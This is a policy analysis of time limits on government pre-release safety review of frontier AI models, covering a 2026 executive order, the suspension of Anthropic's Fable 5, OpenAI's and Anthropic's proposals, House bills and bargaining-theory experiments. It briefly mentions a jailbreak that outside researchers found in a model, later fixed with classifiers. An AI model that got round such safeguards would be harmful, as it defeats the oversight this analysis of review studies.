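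Completing the 30-day preview would not have protected Anthropic either. The agencies had until August to design the framework, so Fable 5 came out before it existed. Even under the framework, the government does not promise to refrain from intervening after a developer completes the preview.

Anthropic was already in a political dispute with the government. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defense secretary had labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic responded with two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. In MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Brad Carson, the president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations but wanted such decisions insulated from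 "impulse and political favoritism". The dispute doesn't prove that the directive was retaliation, but the government could not easily show otherwise without published criteria.

Anthropic's statement included no end date or conditions for lifting the controls. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic and the government spent the following weeks discussing measures to limit misuse of the models' cyber capabilities. On 26 June, Anthropic announced that the government would let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July. By then it had added the new classifiers, which addressed the weakness Amazon's researchers had found, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

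Anthropic also made offers that went beyond fixing the jailbreak. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists expanded early access to future models for government evaluators, information sharing and joint research. This fits the prediction that a developer will concede more when its product stays off the market until the reviewer is satisfied. The evidence is weak because Anthropic already gave the government early access and had publicly supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, so it might have made the same offers even if it had lost no sales.

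CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick described this approval less than a month after the president had disclaimed any preclearance requirement under section 3.

Although the hold had no deadline, it ended sooner than a full 30-day preview would have, perhaps because hundreds of millions of people had lost access and both sides wanted a quick end. But on 12 June neither Anthropic nor its customers could know whether it would last 18 days or six months. A time limit would have helped them plan even if it hadn't shortened the wait.

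### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (CNA and Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had postponed the full launch at the government's request. Based on dates in press reports, OpenAI's vetted partners had exclusive access to the models for 13 days. Government review therefore affected the timing of GPT-5.6, including its most closely studied version, Sol.

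OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it received the request in the same month that the government had forced a competitor to withdraw two models, which must have made refusal look risky. Under a voluntary scheme, how a developer fares if it refuses depends partly on what else the government could do to it.

The 13 days also fell in the partners' stage, for which the order sets no maximum, so the 30-day framework would not have limited this delay even if it had been in force. It is unclear from the published accounts how long officials had the models before 26 June, so the whole review may have taken two weeks or considerably more.

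OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government's role in selecting the partners. He wrote that extensive testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers". Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, had raised a similar concern about the order, warning that such moves could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials can influence competition within the 30 days by favoring one company's partners or by being slow to agree on another's.

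### The framework that nobody outside can read

The 60 days for designing the framework ended on 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The government has classified the benchmarks and thresholds. The framework itself is unclassified, but the government has not published it and would not say when companies would start using it.

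More than a month later, the framework's text was still unavailable. CBS News reported on 10 September that companies have no duty to disclose whether they take part or what the tests find. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had written to the administration asking it to release the framework.

The government has decent reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. Developers could train their models to score just below a published threshold, and foreign governments could learn which attacks American officials fear most. These reasons don't apply to the schedule, because an outsider would learn little about hacking from knowing when the 30 days start, which agency tests first and whether the developer receives a written result.

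That information would matter a good deal to companies other than the three that reviewed the draft, because they also have launches to plan. It would also help Congress judge whether 30 days is enough, since nobody outside the scheme would otherwise know if the agencies regularly ran out of time or finished in a week. The framework may also fill some of the gaps in section 3, for example by setting a date for the agencies to report their findings. It can't make the preview a licensing requirement based on the order alone.

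The secrecy makes it hard to trace the scheme's effect on releases after GPT-5.6. According to CBS News, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, for government review. The article doesn't attribute any delay to that review. A developer can avoid a visible delay by handing over the model while its own staff are still testing it, so an on-time launch doesn't show how long the government had the model.

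### Testing for a second government

Officials outside the United States also test unreleased models. Before the launch of Fable 5, the US government and UK AISI worked on its safeguards during the same few weeks. Testing in parallel doesn't reduce the time either reviewer has, except that the developer's staff must spend hours answering both.

Section 3 of the order refers to "other trusted partners", which seems to put the federal government ahead of everyone else who gets early access. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or mention foreign institutes. If a developer treated UK AISI as a trusted partner, or if American officials asked to finish before the British began, UK AISI would get only the time left before launch.

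If a developer has a final version ready 35 days before its planned launch, the US and UK governments could each test it for 35 days by working in parallel. If they tested in sequence and the US government used its full 30 days, UK AISI would have five, about as long as it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer could postpone the launch to give UK AISI more time, but the order does not call for this.

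UK AISI could start earlier on an unfinished version, but its findings might then describe a model that the developer goes on to change. It could also build on the American results, if officials shared them. The benchmarks for covered models are classified, which would at least complicate sharing, and an institute that relies on another's results can't independently check them. A limit on the first reviewer's time therefore helps the second. Under the May draft's 90 days, a developer with the same schedule could have given the Americans all 35 days, leaving no time for UK AISI.

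### The dates in the White House accord

At the end of September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that relies on the companies to arrange their own oversight. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board supervision (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

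On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's list of them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for internal controls by then, including some that ensure models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

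Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord nonbinding, and the White House's list includes no penalty for missing a date. These deadlines also differ in kind from the 30-day preview. They cover when companies should have an auditor, but not how many days the auditor should get with a new model or whether a launch must wait for the auditor's opinion. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December will have one a month before the minimum standards the auditor would check are due.

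## OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for a review that runs out of time

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for how its own future models should be reviewed. OpenAI would give the reviewer a time limit. Anthropic would leave the length of the review open, but suggests a limit on emergency measures that take a model off the market. Neither company proposes a number of days for its limit.

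### OpenAI's mandatory evaluation

OpenAI dated its blueprint 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Unlike the order, it calls for mandatory testing of the most capable models. CAISI would examine what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

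Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release a model "without penalty" if CAISI missed its statutory deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". OpenAI also wants developers to remain accountable for severe harms, so "without penalty" probably means that a developer wouldn't be punished for skipping the evaluation, not that it would be immune for whatever the model does later.

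One of OpenAI's reasons is iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in frequent steps and fixing problems as users run into them. If each release required a review of unknown length, developers would have an incentive to save up their changes for one large release, which would be harder to test. OpenAI therefore also wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

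OpenAI also wants to avoid a single gatekeeper. Under its blueprint, developers could share a model with private evaluators and researchers before or during CAISI's review, so a model that CAISI hadn't finished testing might still have had some outside scrutiny. But the blueprint doesn't require any of those evaluators or researchers to finish before release.

In a voluntary scheme, a time limit can also persuade developers to take part. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed that developers let CAISI test their models two or three weeks before release. They expected developers to prefer a short, defined testing period to a mandatory regime, or to being blamed for an attack that testing might have prevented. This argument gives little support for a time limit in OpenAI's plan, which would make participation mandatory.

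Two other parts of the blueprint limit the effect of the release default. The duty to undergo evaluation would begin only after CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, so CAISI should miss few deadlines at first. OpenAI doesn't specify who would decide that CAISI was ready. OpenAI also recommends that federal agencies keep frontier systems off government devices unless the systems have undergone a "recognized safety evaluation". A developer that released a model after CAISI ran out of time might therefore lose government customers until CAISI or another recognized evaluator finished.

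The blueprint has no rule for delays that the developer causes. If a developer took ten days to answer CAISI's questions, those ten days would apparently count toward CAISI's review period. Congress could fix this by letting CAISI pause the period while it waits for answers.

In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it hard to argue against an evaluation that has a time limit and can't by itself block a release. He asked what the government would do if the results were alarming. He expected officials to act whether or not a law specifically authorized them to, and he expected the major developers to cooperate. The Fable 5 directive fits the first of these expectations. If he is right, denying CAISI a veto would not stop the government from blocking models, but officials would have to use powers that Congress designed for something else and that may have no deadline.

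### An overloaded reviewer

Fatima Faisal Khan examined the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She objects to the deadline mainly because it removes the last obstacle to release exactly when CAISI is overloaded. CAISI would be busiest when several developers finished powerful models within a few weeks of each other. A developer that wanted to avoid a full evaluation could submit its model then.

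OpenAI would rely on disclosure and liability to restrain developers after that. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because liability can't undo an attack with a biological weapon.

More money would help, though perhaps slowly. CAISI's budget is $15 million a year, and members of Congress have proposed $100 million. Khan argues that even with $100 million, CAISI would find it harder to hire experts than to buy computing power, because testing a model costs much less than training one. The people it needs can earn more at the companies whose models it tests.

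Khan suggests either matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or changing what happens when it misses a deadline, for example by allowing a time-limited extension. She doesn't specify how long the extension would last or what would happen when it ends. If the developer may release the model after a single extension, the default is still release, only at a later date, but if CAISI can renew the extension indefinitely, the default is to hold the model.

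Even a well-designed extension would help only with a temporary overload. Suppose CAISI can complete one evaluation a month. If developers submit two models in May and none in June, a 30-day extension lets it finish both. If they submit 18 models every year, CAISI will have a backlog of six models, or six months' work, after the first year. A 30-day extension can't clear that, so Congress would have to pay for more testers or require fewer evaluations.

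### A reviewer that blocks a release by doing nothing

Defenders of the release default can argue that under an unlimited hold default, where no developer could release a model until CAISI finished its review, Congress could stop new models by cutting CAISI's budget, without voting for a ban. An administration that disliked one company could leave that company's evaluation unstaffed. A company can challenge an agency's reasons for refusing a product, but an agency that hasn't finished its review may not have given any.

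Some supporters of strict review share these worries. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the policy group Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting. Sexton acknowledges that developers release models every few months while agencies such as the FDA can take years to act, and that a president could use control over releases for purposes other than safety. In his view, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to Fable 5's, but only Anthropic received a directive. Khan also accepts the value of not having a single government censor between a company and its release.

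This is a strong argument against an unlimited hold, but a weaker one against a single extension of fixed length, which would let a hostile agency delay a model by a few weeks at most. It also supports only one part of OpenAI's design, the release default, which prevents CAISI from blocking a model by inaction. Congress could keep that default and still give CAISI the power to object. FDA's review of new drug trials already combines the two.

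For AI, a developer could release its model on day 31 unless CAISI had objected in writing, with reasons that a court could review. An understaffed CAISI couldn't stop a model just by being slow, but it could still act on an alarming result. However, if Congress let CAISI object merely because its tests were incomplete, CAISI could again block models by working slowly.

### Anthropic's rule on sufficient time

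Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Under the framework, developers would publish a report on catastrophic risks at least every six months, and regularly have an independent evaluator examine their models and review the latest report. They would also publish a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, when they released a substantially more capable model. Evaluators would not have to finish before each launch, so no review period could expire.

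Anthropic instead suggests that a government agency look for violations in the published material. It lists four:

- The developer failed to complete or publish a required report, system card or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access" for a sound evaluation.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in use.

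The rule on sufficient time would address the stalling that OpenAI's blueprint does not prevent, since a developer that withheld answers until launch day would create evidence that it had broken the rule. The agency could seek a fine or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation, so a developer that gave its evaluator five days with one model could have its next model delayed. In extreme cases, the agency could also seek limits on models already in use.

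Anthropic doesn't define "sufficient", which would let the agency expect six weeks of testing for an unfamiliar kind of model and one week for a minor update. But a developer planning a launch couldn't be sure that three weeks would be enough. A benchmark like the EU Code's 20 business days would reduce that uncertainty and still allow exceptions.

The rule also depends on evaluators being willing to complain. Under the framework, they could publish concerns about the developer's conduct, but an evaluator that hopes for more work from the same company may keep quiet. Anthropic suggests pooled funding to make evaluators less dependent on the companies they review. It also suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high.

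Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the proposals, calls for legal authority beyond that in current law and the bills then in Congress to block or deter dangerous releases. The framework itself presents the violations, remedies and safeguards as options legislators can combine, and would let them start with a lighter version.

### A time limit on the government

Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency would have to sue for a remedy rather than impose one itself. Lawsuits can take months, so Anthropic would allow provisional remedies when a catastrophic risk is imminent. The agency could act immediately, but its measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

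Suppose the period is 21 days and the agency takes a model offline on 1 March. If a judge upholds the measure by 22 March, the model stays offline. If the judge hasn't ruled by then, the developer may restore it. A missed deadline therefore favors the developer, as it does when CAISI doesn't respond in time under OpenAI's plan, and a dangerous model could return because the court is overloaded. Anthropic's alternative is to fast-track the lawsuit, which avoids an accidental lapse but leaves it unclear when the case will end.

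Another option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. This would protect developers from officials who invent a danger, but if government testers found a real danger that the developer and its evaluator had missed, the agency could not act on that finding alone. The government could avoid this problem by serving as the independent evaluator itself, which Anthropic considers ideal in the long run.

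### Time limits in Congress and at Third Way

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office includes neither a review period before release nor a default outcome if a review runs out of time. Developers would have to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it. Private auditors, called independent verification organizations, would check large developers' safety procedures. CAISI would license the auditors, evaluate AI systems and receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

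The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the same two members introduced in the House of Representatives in July, turned part of the draft into a bill. In September, LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill has no review period before release either. Its auditors would report on the largest developers at least every six months. A developer would have 14 days to answer a report, and the auditor would have another seven to judge the answer, but missing either deadline would not stop a release.

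The bill sets time limits on emergency orders. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by harms such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer requested the hearing on the day it received the order and the secretary decided on day 30, the provisional order would lapse seven days later, on day 37, unless a final order had replaced it.

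If the developer requested a hearing, the secretary couldn't issue a final order before deciding the matter. If the secretary hadn't decided by day 45, the provisional order would therefore expire, and the secretary could issue another only on materially different facts. A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but only with a new written finding based on current facts.

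Anthropic's option would require a court's approval to keep a measure in force, but the House bill would largely keep courts out until the secretary issued a final order. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 would have fitted within the bill's provisional period, so Anthropic would probably not have had a hearing before a judge. It would have received a written basis for the order, conditions for lifting it and a latest possible end date. Anthropic did not describe receiving any of these in June.

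The House bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use other laws on other grounds, such as a smaller danger.

Sexton criticizes both the draft and the bill because neither requires anyone to decide before release whether a model is safe. He would bar models that fail the review, and wants decisions to block or release a model to be "time-bound and reversible". That would limit how long a decision lasts, but he proposes no deadline for the review and no default outcome if time runs out. Since he wants vetting to be mandatory before release, a model still under review would presumably have to wait.

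### Sixty percent of the tests on the last day

Suppose a reviewer has planned ten equally long tests of a model and has finished six by day 30, the last day before the scheduled release. At that pace, the other four would take 20 more days. None of the six results is alarming.

| Design | What the developer may do on day 31 | What the reviewer or government may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release the model without penalty | CAISI may recommend mitigations but can't delay the release |
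| One 20-day extension, based on Khan's suggestion | Nothing until the extension ends on day 50 | CAISI may finish the four tests |
| Unlimited hold default | Nothing until CAISI finishes | CAISI may finish on day 50, much later or never |
| Anthropic's framework | Release the model with a system card, if one is due | The evaluator may report that it lacked time, and the agency may then seek a remedy |
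| Great American AI Act draft | Release the model with the required report | Auditors may refer violations to the attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act | Release the model with the required report | The secretary has no grounds for an emergency order |
| Third Way's proposal | Presumably nothing until the review ends | The reviewer may continue, with no stated limit |

If the sixth test showed that the model could help an unskilled attacker shut down a regional power grid, the developer could still release the model on day 31 under OpenAI's blueprint. The developer would normally have to publish CAISI's findings, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether this requirement covers an unfinished evaluation. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of its partial results when the review period ends, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

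Under Anthropic's option of cabined discretion, the agency could act if the independent evaluator tested the released model and concluded that it posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The same test could not trigger a remedy if a government team ran it on its own initiative.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order on day 31 if the result supported a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The order could last up to 45 days, more than enough for the four remaining tests. It would work like Khan's extension, except that the secretary would need evidence of danger, not just a late evaluation, to get the extra time.

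## Models and experiments on bargaining against a deadline

A developer and a reviewer who are still discussing mitigations on day 29 both know what will happen on day 31 if they don't agree, and this affects what each will accept. Economists have studied this kind of bargaining since the 1970s, usually with two people dividing a sum of money. The models below don't include testing a product or learning how dangerous it is, so the results apply only to the part of a review spent negotiating terms.

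### Who makes the last offer

Ingolf Ståhl (1972) and Ariel Rubinstein (1982) analyzed the basic game. Two players, Ana and Ben, divide a sum of 1. Ana proposes a division, and Ben accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, he makes the next proposal, and they keep taking turns. Ståhl's version has a last round, and both players get nothing if it ends without an agreement. A payment that arrives one round later is worth only 0.9 times as much to either player. Economists call the 0.9 the discount factor.

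We can work out what rational players would do by starting from the last round. If there are two rounds, Ben makes the last proposal. He can claim the whole sum, because Ana gets nothing if she refuses. Getting 1 in the second round is worth 0.90 to him in the first, so Ana has to offer him 0.90 at the start and keeps 0.10.

With three rounds, Ana makes the last proposal. In round two, Ben would have to offer her 0.90 and keep 0.10, which is worth 0.09 to him in round one. Ana therefore offers him 0.09 at the start and keeps 0.91, compared with the 0.10 she gets when there are only two rounds.

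Ana's share is 1 minus 0.9 times what the first proposer would keep in a game one round shorter. This gives her 0.18 with four rounds and 0.84 with five, but 0.46 with 20 rounds and 0.58 with 21. If there is no last round, her share *x* must satisfy *x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, which gives about 0.53. Rubinstein proved that this is the only division rational players would agree on in this endless game.

A deadline therefore helps whoever makes the last offer before it, and helps most when there is time for only a few offers. Suppose each side in a 30-day review needs about ten days to prepare an offer and get it approved. There is time for three offers, so the side that opens the talks also makes the last one. But if the other side delays its counteroffer until day 25, that becomes the last offer, because the first side has no time to prepare another.

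### How the expiry default changes the developer's answer

In Ståhl's game, both players get nothing if time runs out before they agree. When a safety review runs out of time, the two sides rarely fare equally, because the default may let the developer release its model anyway.

Suppose release is worth 100 to the developer, and the reviewer's public endorsement is worth another 30 because it reassures customers. The reviewer wants two mitigations: a filter that costs the developer 20, and a restriction to vetted customers that costs 60. The reviewer makes the last offer and endorses the release if the developer accepts.

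Under a release default, the developer gets 100 if it refuses. If it accepts the filter alone, it gets 100 + 30 − 20 = 110, so it accepts. If it accepts both mitigations, it gets 100 + 30 − 80 = 50, so it refuses. The reviewer therefore does best by asking for the filter alone.

If the default is to hold the model off the market permanently, the developer gets nothing by refusing the mitigations. Accepting both leaves it with 50, so it accepts both.

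More generally, the developer will accept mitigations whose total cost is at most the combined value of release and the endorsement, minus its disagreement payoff. Most holds would delay a model rather than stop it forever, which puts the disagreement payoff in between. The table assumes that a model released after a failed negotiation gets no endorsement.

| What happens without an agreement | Developer's disagreement payoff | Highest total cost it will accept | Mitigations it accepts |
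| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release at once | 100 | 30 | Filter |
| Release after a delay that costs 25 | 75 | 55 | Filter |
| Release after a delay that costs 60 | 40 | 90 | Filter and restriction |
| No release | 0 | 130 | Filter and restriction, and up to 50 more |

In this example, a short hold gets the reviewer no more than a release default does. To get both the filter and the restriction, the reviewer needs a hold that would make the developer lose at least 50.

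None of these calculations includes the harm that the mitigations prevent. If the restriction would prevent expected public harm worth 90, it justifies its cost of 60, but it is not adopted under a release default. If it would prevent harm worth only 10, the developer still spends 60 on it under a hold default. The reviewer could also add a third mitigation that costs 45 and prevents harm worth 5. The developer would still accept, because it would be left with 5 and gets nothing by refusing. Each default can therefore produce the wrong set of mitigations, and someone has to estimate the harm separately to know which error is worse.

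Who makes the last offer still matters under a hold default. If the developer does, it can propose the filter alone, and the reviewer must choose between a model with a filter and no model. A reviewer that weighs the model's benefits might accept, but one that worries mainly about being blamed for accidents would probably refuse, and a developer that expects a refusal will offer more.

Under a release default like the one OpenAI proposed, how much the developer concedes would depend on how much customers, insurers and courts care about CAISI's report.

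### Easy agreements early, hard ones on the last day

Rational players in the alternating-offers game agree in the first round, since both can work out how the game would end. Real negotiators often wait. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% of the cases settled during the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. Economists call this concentration of agreements just before a deadline the deadline effect. They have explained it by changing one or another assumption of the simple game.

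*Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information*, by William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2013), models a seller who makes all the offers without knowing how much the buyer values the good. The seller can't commit to a price, so it lowers its price as time passes. Buyers who value the good highly buy early, and the rest wait for a lower price. Sales occur gradually until the deadline, when many happen at once because the price won't fall any further.

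For example, suppose the developer could bear mitigations costing up to either 80 or 40, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. The reviewer wants the strictest mitigations that the developer will accept. The reviewer loses nothing by waiting until the last day, but the developer loses a quarter of whatever it gains from the agreement.

If the developer still hasn't agreed on the last day, the reviewer concludes that it can bear only 40 and asks for 40. A developer that can bear 80 would gain 40 from this, or 30 after the cost of waiting, so on the first day it will accept mitigations that cost up to 50. The reviewer therefore starts by asking for 50. A developer that can bear 80 agrees at once, and one that can bear only 40 agrees on the last day. The reviewer gets 45 on average, compared with 40 if it had asked for 40 from the start.

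Fuchs and Skrzypacz also found that when disagreement has worse consequences, the parties reach more agreements, and a larger share of them at the last moment. A hold default is worse for the developer than a release default, so it should produce more agreements and a stronger deadline effect.

If easy negotiations end early, the products that a reviewer clears on the last day are the ones whose developers found it hardest to comply. Those products might cause more problems later even if the deadline didn't rush anyone, which complicates comparing them with products cleared early.

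Private information can also make some failures unavoidable. In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (2018), two players bargain against a deadline over a sum whose size only one of them knows. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player would gain by changing alone. No equilibrium in that setting is both equal and efficient for every size of the sum, because an informed player who could always get a quick deal by claiming the sum was small would always claim it. A developer has the same reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of a filter. A reviewer can check part of the claim by measuring how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

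### Reputations for stubbornness

Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that bargaining is a "struggle to establish commitments to favorable bargaining positions". *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) traces how later economists turned this idea into formal models. Some treated commitment as an explicit move in the game. Others assumed that a player can't be sure what type of person the opponent is, which gives even a flexible opponent a reason to act stubborn.

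Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, used the second approach to explain the deadline effect. He assumed that each side might be obstinate, meaning it never lowers its demand, and that neither side knows exactly when the deadline will arrive. Rational players imitate the obstinate ones, because an opponent who believes the act will eventually give in. Both hold out until the risk of reaching the deadline without a deal pushes them to concede.

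Players concede late because each may get more if the other concedes first. Suppose two players each demand 0.6 of a sum of 1. A player who concedes gets the remaining 0.4, while a player who waits until the other concedes gets 0.6. But each day of waiting reduces the value of the 0.4, and the deadline may arrive and leave both with nothing.

In equilibrium, each player concedes at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. If a deal loses a fraction *r* of its value each day and *h* is the daily chance that the deadline arrives, this rate *c* satisfies 0.2*c* = 0.4(*r* + *h*), so *c* = 2(*r* + *h*). When a deal loses 1% of its value a day and the deadline is still far off, each player concedes at a rate of 2% a day. When the chance of the deadline arriving rises to 20% a day, the rate rises to 42%. Most deals therefore happen when the deadline is near, and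 some players are still waiting when it arrives.

Jack Fanning of Brown University says the debt-ceiling dispute of 2011 made a strong impression on him when he was a graduate student. Congress argued for weeks while the government approached default, and reached a deal just in time.

Fanning also found that when obstinate players are extremely rare and stick to fixed demands, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, no matter how impatient each player is. This solution maximizes the product of the two players' gains over their disagreement payoffs. When they divide money and value it equally, each gets their disagreement payoff plus half of whatever is left. If the expiry default gave one player 0.6 and the other nothing, they would split the remaining 0.4 equally and end up with 0.8 and 0.2. A developer would then lose nothing by being in a hurry, but its share would still depend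 on the expiry default.

A reviewer has an extra motive to seem stubborn, because the same developer will be back with another model in a few months. Concessions today would encourage the developer to hold out next time. The developer has the same motive, so both may let the first few reviews run to the last day to establish a reputation for stubbornness.

A party that can end the talks can also apply pressure by threatening to do so. Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, studied bargainers who threaten to make no further concessions and to leave the talks unless the other side accepts their demand. The threats are credible because rational bargainers can mimic obstinate ones. A developer that announces its launch date in the middle of a review makes a similar threat, which it can carry out when the period ends only if the default is release rather than hold.

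### Commitment to rejected offers

A player can also create a commitment by turning down an offer. Fershtman and Seidmann's *Deadline effects and inefficient delay in bargaining with endogenous commitment* (1993) assumes that a player who rejects an offer can't accept a worse one later. This happens when negotiators answer to somebody else. A reviewer that has publicly called a filter inadequate would find it embarrassing to approve a weaker one a week later.

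If the players are also patient, with a discount factor close to 1, they delay their agreement until the deadline. For example, suppose there are two rounds, Ana now offers Ben half the sum, and a coin toss will decide who makes the final offer. If Ben rejects the offer and Ana wins the toss, she has to give him at least 0.50, because he can't accept less than he has already rejected. If Ben wins, he can take everything, because Ana hasn't rejected any offer. Rejecting is worth 0.75 to him on average, or 0.675 with a discount factor of 0.9. So he rejects the even split, although the toss would be worth at most 0.50 to him on average if Ana had offered him nothing.

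Ana would have to offer about 0.82 to get an agreement in the first round, which would leave her 0.18. She does better by making a worthless offer and waiting for the coin toss, which is worth 0.45 to her because she has a half chance of getting the whole sum a round later. The players waste a tenth of the sum on a delay that both could foresee. In this example, Ana would offer enough to get an early agreement only if the discount factor were below about 0.76.

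Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina point out that such commitments affect a negotiator's bargaining power and can cause inefficiency. They consider talks in which a government can impose a deadline at any time, so the parties find it harder to plan their last offers.

If this mechanism causes delay in safety reviews, confidential talks should help. Either side can then reject an offer and later accept a slightly worse one, provided both have agreed not to hold past offers against each other. But the public learns less about what the reviewer wanted and what the developer refused.

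### Offers that arrive too late

In the explanations above, players can deliver offers instantly. In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, Ma and Manove (1993) assumed instead that each offer takes a random time to arrive, with every delay up to some maximum equally likely. Players can also postpone making an offer.

A player who waits leaves the opponent less time to answer with a counteroffer, but risks the offer arriving too late. Suppose transmission takes between zero and ten hours, with all times in that range equally likely. An offer sent four hours before the deadline has a 40% chance of arriving in time. To be certain it arrives in time, the player has to send it ten hours ahead, but if it arrives quickly, the opponent may have time to reject it and reply.

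In Ma and Manove's equilibrium, players wait at first, then make and reject offers, and agree late in the game, if at all. They sometimes miss the deadline even though both would have preferred a deal. On average they split the sum almost evenly, because the random delay means neither player can count on making the last offer.

Delays can also occur after an agreement. In Fanning's *Supplement to “Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines”* (2016), everyone knows the deadline, but nobody knows how long a deal will take to implement. He gives the example of sports teams that agree on a player transfer before midnight but don't finish the paperwork in time. His explanation of the deadline effect extends to this case.

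Mitigations fit this version well. If the two sides agree on day 28 to add a new filter, the developer still has to train it and the reviewer has to test it. Under a release default, the developer might release the model without the filter on day 31, even though it agreed to the filter in good faith. An earlier deadline for agreeing on terms would leave time for training and testing. The chemicals law sets a similar early cutoff for EPA's orders.

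The explanations call for different remedies. If the cause is private information, demands should soften gradually. If it is stubbornness, a long standoff should end in sudden surrender. If the parties fear being held to offers they reject, serious offers should appear only at the end. If timing is uncertain, late offers should sometimes fail by accident. A dated record of offers from real reviews would help to distinguish the explanations, although several causes could operate in the same review.

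### Deadlines in the laboratory

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker (1988) compiled results from experiments in which pairs of people bargained over a computer network within a fixed time. Many pairs agreed in the final moments. Gneezy and colleagues later reported that this pattern changed far less than other features of the outcome when the experimenters varied the terms of the bargaining.

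People might finish late simply because bargaining takes time, so the experiments needed a comparison without a deadline. Gneezy and colleagues made this comparison using what they called the reverse ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, worth five cents each. If the responder rejects the offer, the proposer can raise it or quit. If the proposer quits, both get nothing.

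Without a deadline, a responder who expects the proposer to care only about money should keep rejecting offers. The proposer would rather raise the offer than quit with nothing, so in theory the responder ends up with 24 tokens and the proposer with one. A deadline reverses this prediction, because the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token, leaving the responder no time to ask for more.

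The researchers recruited 96 people, mostly undergraduates at Boston University, Harvard and MIT, and had each person play 25 games with changing partners. Some sessions had a one-minute limit, others had a three-minute limit, and the rest had no limit. With another 63 people, the researchers tested a version in which the proposer could abandon one responder and start again with a second. The failure rates in the table are calculated from the number of games played and the number of agreements the researchers report.

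| Condition | Average accepted offer, out of 25 tokens | Games without an agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One responder, no deadline | 13.34 | 13% |
| One responder, three minutes | 11.48 | 20% |
| One responder, one minute | 10.52 | 22% |
| Two responders, no deadline | 10.60 | Under 1% |
| Two responders, three minutes | 8.45 | Under 1% |

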